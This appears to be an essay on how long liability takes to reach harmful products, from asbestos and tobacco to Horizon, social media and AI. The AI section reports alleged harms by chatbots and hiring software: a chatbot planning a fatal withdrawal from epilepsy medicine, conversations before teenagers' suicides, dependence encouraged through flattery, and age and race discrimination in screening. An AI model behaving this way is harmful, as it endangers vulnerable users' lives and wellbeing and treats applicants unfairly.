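So managers responded quickly to the prospect of claims that were years away, some of which would never come. That counts against the idea that nobody in a company looks twenty years ahead. But buying a profitable business protects a firm from the cost of cancer claims without preventing cancer. Sales rose by about as much as assets, which suggests that the spending did not go mainly to protecting workers, though some of it may have. A larger firm is more likely to be able to pay people who fall ill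 later, but money already paid to shareholders is no longer available to them.

### Insurance for long-delayed claims

In theory, insurance could make firms pay now for the risk of a distant lawsuit. If an insurer can see how careful a firm is and sets the premium accordingly, a careless firm pays more every year, and even a manager who plans to leave soon will notice. Katzman cites fire insurance as the best example. Insurers research fire safety, inspect buildings and charge less for safe ones.

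The US government tried to create a market like that for pollution. Under a 1976 hazardous waste law, firms that treated or stored the waste had to prove they could pay for damage, up to $6 million a year for gradual leaks. Firms that could not show they had enough money of their own had to buy insurance. By 1983 at least a dozen insurers sold policies for gradual pollution, and more than 40 had joined a pool to share the risk. Then the London firms that insured the insurers withdrew. By the end of 1984 about eight sellers were left worldwide, and only two of them covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. By the summer of 1986 only one seller remained. Congress twice postponed the insurance requirement.

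Gradual pollution is hard to insure for much the same reasons that it is hard to sue over. Chemical disasters are too rare for insurers to set prices from past losses. If a chemical turns out to be harmful, every firm that made it may face claims at once. Courts might also recognise new kinds of injury after the insurer has set the premium, or make one firm pay for what others did, so a careful firm could cost its insurer as much as a careless one.

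Insurers call claims that arrive long after the conduct "long-tail" claims. *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* describes how their rise, beginning about fifty years ago, transformed both insurance law and tort law. One result was narrower policies. Gormley and Matsa note that the policies available to the firms they studied typically paid only for suits filed while the policy was in force. An insurer selling such a policy for one year has little reason to charge for a cancer that will appear in 2045, so the firm does not learn of that risk from its premium.

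Katzman favoured insurance as a way to make firms careful with little regulation, and he hoped the market would recover as insurers got better at judging chemical risks. But his own account is discouraging, because cover disappeared just when the law began to require it.

### Bankruptcy as a shield

Some firms have tried to get the protection that bankruptcy gave Manville and Purdue without putting the main business into bankruptcy. The best-known method uses a Texas law that lets a company divide itself in two and choose which half gets the debts.

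In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson was facing about 38,000 claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. It used the Texas law to split a subsidiary into two companies. One kept the consumer business, and the other took the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy within days, which stopped the lawsuits. In January 2023 a federal appeal court dismissed the case because the new company could draw on its wealthy parent's funding and was not in financial distress. Judges rejected two further attempts, the last in March 2025. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building products company, had done the same with its asbestos claims in 2017, and eight years later the case was still open.

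Johnson & Johnson argued that a single settlement would pay people sooner and more evenly than thousands of trials. That can be true, and it resembles the defence of Manville's bankruptcy. But a rich company that expects to cap its claims this way has less reason to be careful, because it will plan to pay only what it puts into the new company. The failures of Johnson & Johnson's filings should have made other companies less confident that they can do this. But the filings took three and a half years to fail, and a firm that owes money without interest gains from every year of delay.

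### Evidence that expected suits improve safety

Akey and Appel mention two studies from 2002 with more positive results. Anna Alberini and David Austin found fewer environmental accidents in American states that made polluters liable without proof of negligence, although some economic activity also moved. Sarah Stafford found that the same kind of liability encouraged firms to comply with environmental rules.

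Dewees reports a study from the 1980s in which RAND interviewed senior managers in the chemical, drug and semiconductor industries and at small firms. The managers said environmental claims, product claims and suits for wrongful dismissal were the kinds of liability that most affected what they did. Their environmental concerns were mainly about toxic waste in the ground, which Superfund covers, and much less about ordinary air and water pollution. This fits the chemical industry's own surveys, in which member companies cut the waste they generated by about half between 1981 and 1985 while their sales rose, though disposal rules also got stricter in those years.

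Dewees found that the common law alone had much less effect. He reviewed eight studies of industries or regions that had substantially reduced their pollution. Lawsuits played no part in half of these reductions and a modest part in the rest. Pittsburgh got rid of its smoke in the decade after the Second World War by enforcing local regulations. Federal rules cut lead emissions per mile driven by 94% between 1970 and 1985, when suing each motorist would have been impractical. Dewees concludes that a lawsuit decades after the discharge may fail to deter "all but the most foresighted firms".

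His review left out defective products and workplace exposure, where claimants sue far more often, so it offers little evidence about drugs or asbestos. He also doesn't think regulators did their job well. By his account, the Environmental Protection Agency had set limits for only five hazardous air pollutants under one section of the law, although its own study had identified 43 candidates. In 1984 the National Research Council found no toxicity data for more than 80% of the chemicals covered by the main federal law on toxic substances.

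As Carroll and colleagues at RAND recognised, the spread of asbestos claims to firms with only a loose connection to the material is another reason to doubt that distant lawsuits make firms careful. Liability encourages care only if what a firm pays depends on what it did. A plumbing supplier that pays because the firms actually responsible are bankrupt could not have avoided paying by being more careful, so its managers have no precaution to take next time.

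### Lawsuits as a catalyst

Engstrom and Rabin make a different case for litigation, which they call the "catalyst" theory. They argue that a suit can change conduct even if the plaintiffs win no money, because it draws attention to a danger and forces the company to hand over documents. The documents turn public opinion against the company, which makes it easier for politicians, regulators and other businesses to act.

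Tobacco is their main example. Minnesota's case alone uncovered about 35 million pages of documents. A 1990 *Fortune* survey ranked Philip Morris the second most admired corporation in the United States, but by 1999 another national survey found that it had the worst reputation. In February 1994 David Kessler, the head of the FDA, announced mounting evidence that cigarette makers controlled nicotine levels to satisfy addiction. He relied mainly on a document from Rose Cipollone's lawsuit, which had won no money. In 1996, two years before the states' settlement, the FDA used three decades of internal company papers to justify its claim that it could regulate cigarettes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no such power, and Congress granted it in 2009.

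The opioid suits had some quicker effects. McKesson, one of the three big distributors, stopped supplying controlled drugs to a West Virginia pharmacy after one of its leaders read a court filing. According to the filing, the pharmacy was filling more than 150 prescriptions a day from a single pain clinic. The pharmacy soon closed. Purdue stopped promoting opioids to doctors in February 2018, while its largest cases were still undecided.

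Engstrom and Rabin call their conclusions tentative, since it is hard to show what moved public opinion, let alone Congress. Cigarette taxes and indoor smoking bans spread in the same years as the state suits, but some towns had already restricted smoking because of research on second-hand smoke. They also accept that suits can have no effect or backfire, as when suits against gun makers led legislatures to protect the industry. The McKesson story is more convincing than the polls, because it links a particular decision to a particular document.

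The theory also depends on company papers becoming public. Tobacco companies kept most of theirs secret for decades, so the lawsuits of the 1950s and 1960s had very little effect. In the opioid cases, the federal government held a database showing where every pill had been sold. The judge gave it to the claimants on condition that they keep it secret. News organisations appealed and won in 2019, and the public could then see which companies had sent the most pills to the worst-hit towns between 2006 and 2012.

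## How fast has liability reached software and online platforms?

The opioid claimants could trace every pill because the government kept a database. Software can log much more, but the firm that makes or runs it usually holds the logs. Claims over two digital products, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system and social media, have now gone far enough to compare with those over asbestos and tobacco.

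### The Post Office's missing money

In 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied it through a British subsidiary. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. Horizon used each branch's transactions to calculate how much cash should be there. If there was less, the Post Office treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt, and many sub-postmasters paid it out of their savings.

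Software errors produced some of the shortfalls. At Callendar Square in Falkirk, a fault stopped one terminal from registering what another had done, so the same transfer of cash could be recorded twice and the branch appeared to be thousands of pounds short. The Post Office suspected theft and prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters itself, since English law lets anyone bring a criminal prosecution. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Some went to prison, others went bankrupt, and at least seven people died by suicide, according to *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026).

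### A rule that trusts computers

From the mid-1980s, prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, thought this requirement served little purpose. Parliament removed it from April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then fell back on an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

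Presuming that a machine works is sensible for clocks and traffic lights, because otherwise every minor case would need an engineer. The presumption works badly for rare faults in large systems. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software gets 9,999 of every 10,000 accounts right. Most people would call that reliable, but it would still produce about 62 false shortfalls a year. A court cannot determine whether a particular shortfall was real by presuming that the system generally works.

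A sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults to overcome the presumption, and Fujitsu had that evidence. Its engineers recorded problems and how to deal with them in a Known Error Log. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for Fujitsu's data before her trial in 2010 and got only part of it. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 the Post Office's barrister advised that the engineer had known about faults and failed to disclose them. Lawyers for the convicted sub-postmasters did not see that advice until 2020.

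### Why it took 550 claimants

After dismissing Julie Wolstenholme, a sub-postmistress in Cleveleys, Lancashire, the Post Office sued to recover its equipment, and she counterclaimed. A computer expert examined the records of her calls to the helpline and concluded that the system was faulty. The Post Office paid her £187,000 in a confidential settlement in 2004. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, of Bridlington in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £26,000, he had neither a lawyer nor an expert at his trial. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

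Alan Bates, whose contract the Post Office had ended in 2003, started a campaign group in 2009. The group's claim reached the High Court in 2016 and grew to about 550 people. It needed that many mainly because of the cost. The claimants' side spent about £46 million, or £84,000 each, which is more than many of them had lost. A litigation funder, which pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings, would not have backed one person with a £30,000 claim. The size of the group was also evidence, because the helpline had told many callers that nobody else was having trouble.

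In *Bates v Post Office*, the Post Office first disputed that the error log was relevant, then argued that it belonged to Fujitsu. Once the claimants had the log and thousands of engineers' fault reports, both sides' experts agreed that at least 12 faults had probably caused lasting errors in branch accounts. On 16 December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the software contained 29 bugs or defects, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing.

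The Post Office had settled a few days earlier for £57.75 million. After paying the lawyers and the funder, the claimants had about £12 million left, or roughly £21,000 each. The government has since set up further compensation schemes, though Hyde describes the process as slow and adversarial.

The ruling did not clear anyone's criminal record. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but it had to take each case separately. In January 2024 a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, and in May Parliament passed an act that quashed convictions across England, Wales and Northern Ireland in one step. As with mesothelioma in 2006, legislators needed only months once the courts had established the facts and the public was angry. The act left out about 100 sub-postmasters prosecuted by the benefits department, whose review of those cases has been slow, according to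 Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). MPs want ministers to clear the remaining Horizon shortfall claims by the end of the year and Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately, as Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports.

### Section 230

Unlike the Post Office, social media companies had a statute written to protect them. In the early 1990s American courts treated an online service that removed some offensive posts as a publisher, responsible for the posts it missed, while a service that removed nothing was safer. Congress wanted services to moderate, so in 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides. Courts read this broadly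 from 1997, and for two decades they dismissed most claims over what users had posted.

Claimants eventually got around it by suing over the product instead of the posts. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, let their parents sue Snap, the app's maker. The parents argued that Snap had designed a filter that encouraged speeding, and did not object to any message.

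Claims about teenagers' mental health use the same reasoning, as do more recent suits over chatbots:

1. Section 230 covers liability for other people's content.
2. The company chose features such as a feed that never ends, videos that start by themselves and frequent notifications.
3. Those features lead children to use the app compulsively, whatever they are looking at.
4. The company is therefore answering for its own conduct.

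Step 3 is the weak point, because a feed can hold people for hours only if it has posts in it. Judges have disagreed about it. Thousands of federal cases are before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, and thousands of Californian ones are before Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. In October 2023 Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims but let negligence claims against all the companies proceed, and she held that harm from infinite scroll could support a claim. A month later Gonzalez Rogers also let much of the litigation continue, ruling that the companies owed users a duty as makers of products (JURIST, *California federal judge rejects social media platforms' effort to dismiss lawsuit*, 2023). But she treated infinite scroll as a way of publishing other people's posts, which Section 230 protects.

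In April 2026, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts sided with the state in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The state alleged that Meta had designed Instagram to exploit children's neurological vulnerability. For example, it alleged that Instagram deliberately delays showing a new post after a user swipes to refresh the feed, which it compared to a slot machine. The court held that Section 230 does not protect companies from liability for harm caused by their own design or their own false statements about safety. Law professor Goldman argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits the law in Massachusetts and perhaps eliminates it.

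How early a company can appeal also affects the delay. Meta asked the Ninth Circuit to review Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before any trial, arguing that Section 230 spares companies from being sued at all. The judges refused on 10 August 2026, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). Their opinion, published by FindLaw as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, treats Section 230 as a defence to liability, so a company must normally lose the case before it can appeal, which shortens the claimants' wait. The digital rights group EFF objects that small services without Meta's money will now have to pay to defend lawsuits they would eventually win, and may take down lawful posts to avoid being sued.

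### Two verdicts in two days

On 24 March 2026, after a day of deliberation, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the dangers its platforms posed to children (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). The jury counted 75,000 breaches of the state's consumer law, and at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, Meta owed $375 million. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher. The state did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. In August, at the end of the trial's second phase, the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million (Ortutay and Yu 2026, *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*).

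The Los Angeles verdict came a day later. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who saw the two verdicts as the end of the industry's "free rein". This claimant, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M., did have to prove that the product had injured her. She said that addiction to Instagram and YouTube since childhood had caused her depression and anxiety. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, had won the first Vioxx verdict in 2005. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70% and Google 30%, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

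Kuhl had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 9 June she refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and Google has said it will appeal too.

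### Settlements in place of verdicts

The states began investigating Meta in 2021, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office, and dozens of them sued the company in 2023. Their federal trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Four of the 29 states in the case went first, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers would decide the outcome with a jury serving only as an adviser (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*).

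The trial lasted eight days. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay 51 states and territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals accept similar protections for children (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). The Georgia Attorney General's Office calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s (*Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History*, 2026). New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement.

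The full amount would cost Meta about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its annual revenue. The design changes may matter more. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, an end to displaying like counts, and an independent auditor. The agreement needs court approval.

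Individual claimants are also settling, usually on confidential terms. Two teenagers were to test their claims against Meta and Snap in the second Los Angeles trial, where jury selection began on 28 October. Meta settled with the second teenager two days later, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap settled on 2 November, the first day of the week of opening statements. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both teenagers. The next two teenagers chosen after K.G.M. had each settled or dropped the case, and the first school district chosen had settled with every company.

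These were bellwether trials, and Goldman points out in Bansal (2026), *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, that a test case that settles does not show what the other claims are worth. More than 6,000 claims are pending, and by early November a jury had decided only K.G.M.'s. Settling also keeps company documents out of open court. A campaigner against Snap thinks the company settled for that reason, though a company might equally settle because one sympathetic claimant could win a huge sum.

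### Does the science support the verdicts?

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and by how much. In 2013, Ethan Kross and colleagues texted 82 young adults five times a day for two weeks and found that the more they used Facebook, the worse they felt at the next text. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) provides stronger evidence. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, and students' mental health worsened at colleges that got it, relative to those still waiting. In 2023 the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety.

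By contrast, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. Unhappy teenagers may also use their phones more, which would explain part of the doubled risk. Even if social media caused the whole increase, a relative risk of 2 gives a probability of causation of exactly 50%, and a civil claimant needs more than 50%.

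Section 230 limits the claim to particular features, so K.G.M. had to show that the design harmed her, separately from anything she saw. Neither side's studies quite test that, because they mostly measure hours of use or the arrival of a whole platform. The argument that got her past Section 230 therefore made her case harder to prove scientifically. The law professor Gregory Dickinson tells Bansal that this gives the companies decent defences on causation, but that the point is a subtle one to put to a jury.

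Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that Kuhl let the claimants' experts testify, provided the claimants did not try to hold a company liable for allowing harmful content to exist. Showing that a company failed to take reasonable care also requires less science than showing that it caused one woman's depression. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research, including a 2019 slide on which staff wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The research is good evidence that the company knew of a risk. On causation, the verdict resembles those over glyphosate, which juries reached before scientists had agreed.

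Platforms may have better evidence, because they routinely test a new feature by giving it to some users and not others. This is the same kind of randomised comparison that ended sales of Vioxx. If Meta ever measured teenagers' moods in such a test of infinite scroll, the results could answer the jury's question.

### Data harms that fail at the door

In many cases about digital harms, courts never consider causation. A claimant in an American federal court must first have standing, the requirement that defeated the challengers to the asbestos rule. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made standing harder to establish for errors and leaks in personal data.

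In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A jury awarded more than $60 million to a class of 8,185 people whose files had the same kind of alert. Federal law allows fixed damages, without proof of loss, for wilful breaches of the credit reporting rules.

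The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that most of the class members could not sue for damages. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had a real injury, much like defamation. The other 6,332 had false alerts in their files, but no business had seen them during the period in question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared such an alert to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that someone might see the alert later could justify a court order to correct the file, but not damages, unless the risk itself had caused separate harm. The four dissenters replied that Congress had given these people a right to accurate files and TransUnion had violated it.

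The ruling removes 77% of the liability a firm would consider when deciding how carefully to match names. The same reasoning makes many data breach claims harder to bring, because people whose details are stolen may suffer no fraud for years, and may then be unable to tell which of several breaches led to it. Federal courts still disagree about when a leak is enough to let someone sue. State courts can set their own rules on standing. Illinois, for example, lets people claim a fixed sum when a company collects their face or fingerprint data without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle such a case.

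States can also sue on the public's behalf. In 2018 newspapers reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the Facebook data of millions of people. Most of them would struggle to name any loss. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after jurors found over 43 million violations connected with what Meta had told users about their data (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta says it will appeal. The award to one small state is larger than the August settlement with 51 states and territories, so fixed penalties can produce far too much liability as well as too little.

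### Science, immunity and access to records

The Horizon case took 19 years from the first faults in Fujitsu's records to Fraser's ruling, and almost none of that time was spent establishing the science. An expert had diagnosed the problem by 2004 from one woman's helpline calls. No statute protected the Post Office, although the presumption that computers work correctly had a similar effect in criminal trials. The case was slow because the sub-postmasters did not hold the records and getting them was expensive. Smokers had the same trouble getting the tobacco companies' papers, but they knew they had lung cancer, whereas many sub-postmasters could not tell whether they had made a mistake themselves.

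Social media cases have moved much faster than tobacco cases. The states reached a settlement in 2026, four years after the first addiction suits, compared with 44 years for cigarettes and 21 for opioids. Much of the difference comes from when the companies' internal documents became public. The tobacco companies' papers came out about 40 years after the first smoker sued, while Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's documents before the first addiction suit. Lawyers and attorneys general could also copy the tobacco and opioid cases.

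Section 230 probably explains most of the delay before 2022, when few lawyers would have taken such a case, and lawyers have argued over it ever since. An appeal court could still overturn the result by deciding that an endless feed is a form of publishing, which Section 230 protects. Scientific disagreement has caused less delay than it did for asbestos, but only because the courts have not waited for researchers to agree. If the researchers who doubt the harm turn out to be right, these fast-moving cases will look more like the suits over Bendectin, a drug blamed for birth defects without good evidence, than the suits over Vioxx.

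| Date | Horizon | Social media and young people's mental health |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1999 | 2004, Facebook; 2010, Instagram |
| First credible warning | 2000, in Fujitsu's own fault records; 2004, outside expert | 2013, small study of young adults; 2019, Meta's research on teenage girls |
| Scientific consensus | 2019, experts on both sides agree on the faults | None |
| First suit | Early 2000s, Wolstenholme's counterclaim; 2016, group claim | 2022 |
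| First lasting win | 2019 (*Bates*) | None; the 2026 Los Angeles verdict is under appeal |
| General settlement | 2019, for the group of 550 | 2026, Meta with 51 states and territories, subject to court approval |
| Main regulatory act or withdrawal | 2024, act quashing convictions | 2025, Australia bars under-16s from holding accounts; no US federal limit |
| Legal lag | 19 years from the first warning, or 15 from the expert's report | No win yet after 13 years |

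## Which harms from AI would meet the same delays?

AI can cause very different kinds of harm. A chatbot can give one person dangerous advice in a single conversation, while a hiring tool can reject slightly too many people from one group for years without anyone noticing. The older cases took so long mostly because the injury was slow to appear, it was unclear whose product was to blame, there were other possible causes, or the defendant held the records. Some AI harms share nearly all of these features, and others have hardly any.

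| Harm | Example | When it appears | What a claimant would struggle to prove | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To an identified person, soon after use | A patient dies after a chatbot plans her withdrawal from a medicine | Days to months | That she would otherwise have lived | Opioid overdoses |
| Slow harm to users | Doctors find fewer growths after getting used to AI help | Months to years | That she has lost something a court can price | Social media |
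| Statistical harm | A screening tool calls back fewer people from one group | At once, but out of sight | That the tool changed her own result | PFOA |
| Through someone else's misuse | A gunman consults a chatbot | At once | That the developer owed her a duty | Opioid distributors |
| From many systems acting together | The stock market plunge of May 2010 | Within minutes | Which system did it | Climate damage |
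| Sudden catastrophe | An epidemic of a germ designed with AI | Days to weeks | Perhaps little, but no firm could pay | None |

### A death soon after use

In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death earlier that year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Her parents did not have to wait for a disease to develop or work out which company to sue.

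They may also have a written record, since chatbot services usually store conversations. Clarence Borel had to recall from memory which brands of insulation he had worked with over 33 years. By contrast, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died after talking to ChatGPT, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). A log like that shows what the product contributed, though it can't show what the boy would have done without it.

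*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of these cases to get far. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. In October she sued the company, and also Google because of its close ties to the company. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability, and wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, ten months before the trial was due. Character Technologies had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its chatbots.

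Conway's ruling was preliminary and binds no other judge, and the settlement ended the chance of an appeals ruling that might have bound other judges. Claude Tomplait's settlements with the asbestos makers also ended the chance of such a ruling.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. They allege that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Tobacco companies used a similar argument to defeat smokers' lawsuits for forty years, although jurors may be less willing to blame a 16-year-old. Fifteen months after *Raine v. OpenAI* began, KQED reported that the families suing in San Francisco were still learning whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

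### Losing a skill

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. If the AI caused the drop, six patients in every hundred went home with a growth that the doctors would once have found. About 78 in every hundred were told they had none, so each of them has only about an 8% chance of being among the six. The study compared two periods, so a heavier workload might also explain the drop.

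If a doctor who has lost some skill by relying on AI misses a growth that turns into cancer, the patient would probably sue the doctor. The doctor has no obvious claim against anyone for the lost skill, because negligence law compensates bodily injury and financial loss far more readily than a weakened ability. Few people would even notice such a loss in themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

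Governments can sue over this kind of harm without proving it person by person. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the separate suits that eight US states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were not. The harms they list include damage to critical thinking, and dependence that the company allegedly encouraged through flattery and imitated emotion. Accusing a company of misleading the public, as New Mexico did with Meta, gets a case over slow harm to court sooner, but any penalty goes to the state.

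### Three in ninety-three

Suppose a company uses software to choose which job applicants to call back. The software calls back 10% of one group and 7% of another, equally qualified group.

Out of every 100 applicants in the second group, the company calls back 7 and rejects 93. Without the software's bias it would have called back 10, so it wrongly rejected 3 of the 93. Each rejected applicant has about a 3% chance of being one of those three. The probability formula for diseases gives the same answer, because the bias raised the risk of rejection only from 90% to 93%. A 3% chance is far short of what a civil court requires, so all 93 would lose an ordinary injury claim.

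Among 10,000 applicants from the second group, 300 miss out on a callback because of the software. If a callback is worth $5,000 (a one in ten chance of a job worth $50,000 to the applicant), the group loses $1.5 million. The employer would pay nothing, and the loss divided among all 9,300 rejected applicants would be about $161 each, far too little for a lawyer to take a single claim.

American anti-discrimination law deals with this by making the selection practice itself unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the US Supreme Court considered a power company that required a school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded many more Black than white workers and had no shown connection with doing the work. The court held that they were illegal whatever the company had intended. Congress wrote the procedure into law in 1991:

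1. The claimants identify a practice and use group figures to show that it shuts out one group more than another.
2. The employer must then show that the practice relates to the job and that the business needs it.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimants can still win by showing that a less lopsided practice would serve as well and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

At the first step, nobody has to show that the practice changed her own result. Federal enforcement agencies treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and a 7% rate is below four-fifths of a 10% rate. Judges also consider whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 applicants in each group, the difference between 7% and 10% is three callbacks, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap between those rates that large less than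 one time in fifty. A small employer may therefore never have enough applicants to rule out chance, while a software company that screens applicants for thousands of employers could.

After finding a violation, judges still have to decide who should be paid. In a 1974 case about an Alabama pipe maker, the Fifth Circuit allowed courts to calculate back pay for a whole class when nobody could reconstruct which workers would have got which jobs. Under that approach, the 93 applicants would share three people's losses, much like the proportional payments economists have proposed for diseases.

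The statutes mainly cover jobs and housing, so they would not help people who get worse advice from a chatbot because of how they write. Claimants who rely only on group effects under the main employment statute can recover back pay but not damages for distress. Two federal appeal courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue over group effects under the age discrimination law. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to cases based on group effects, though private claimants can still bring them.

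Investigators can test software by running it again, a form of proof that chemicals don't allow. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose system automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had discovered this by sending the same application twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only when she gave the later date. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

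That rule was crude. A system that has learned from past hiring decisions may never be given a birth date, and may respond instead to something that correlates with age, such as graduation year. Still, an expert with a copy of the system could rerun all 93 rejected applications with such details changed and see which results changed. The 3% figure reflects what an applicant can know without access to the software. No one can run a similar test for a cancer that a chemical made slightly more common.

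### Four years of *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, in February 2023. He alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

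The employers made the hiring decisions, so it took 17 months to settle whether he could sue the software company. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join a group claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 a ruling also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

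On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group and to refuse wider classes, which it says could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer turns them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

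Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. Comparing the two groups of employers makes sense, but applicants' descriptions are too imprecise to reveal a small bias. In the invented example, 90 people in 100 hear nothing from a fair employer and 93 hear nothing from a biased one, so applicants would describe both the same way. Only callback rates by age could distinguish the two, so missing age data protects the company much as missing research can protect a drug maker from expert witnesses.

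Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued. Borel and his widow took the same time to go from filing to a final win on appeal.

### Misuse, and software that nobody instructed

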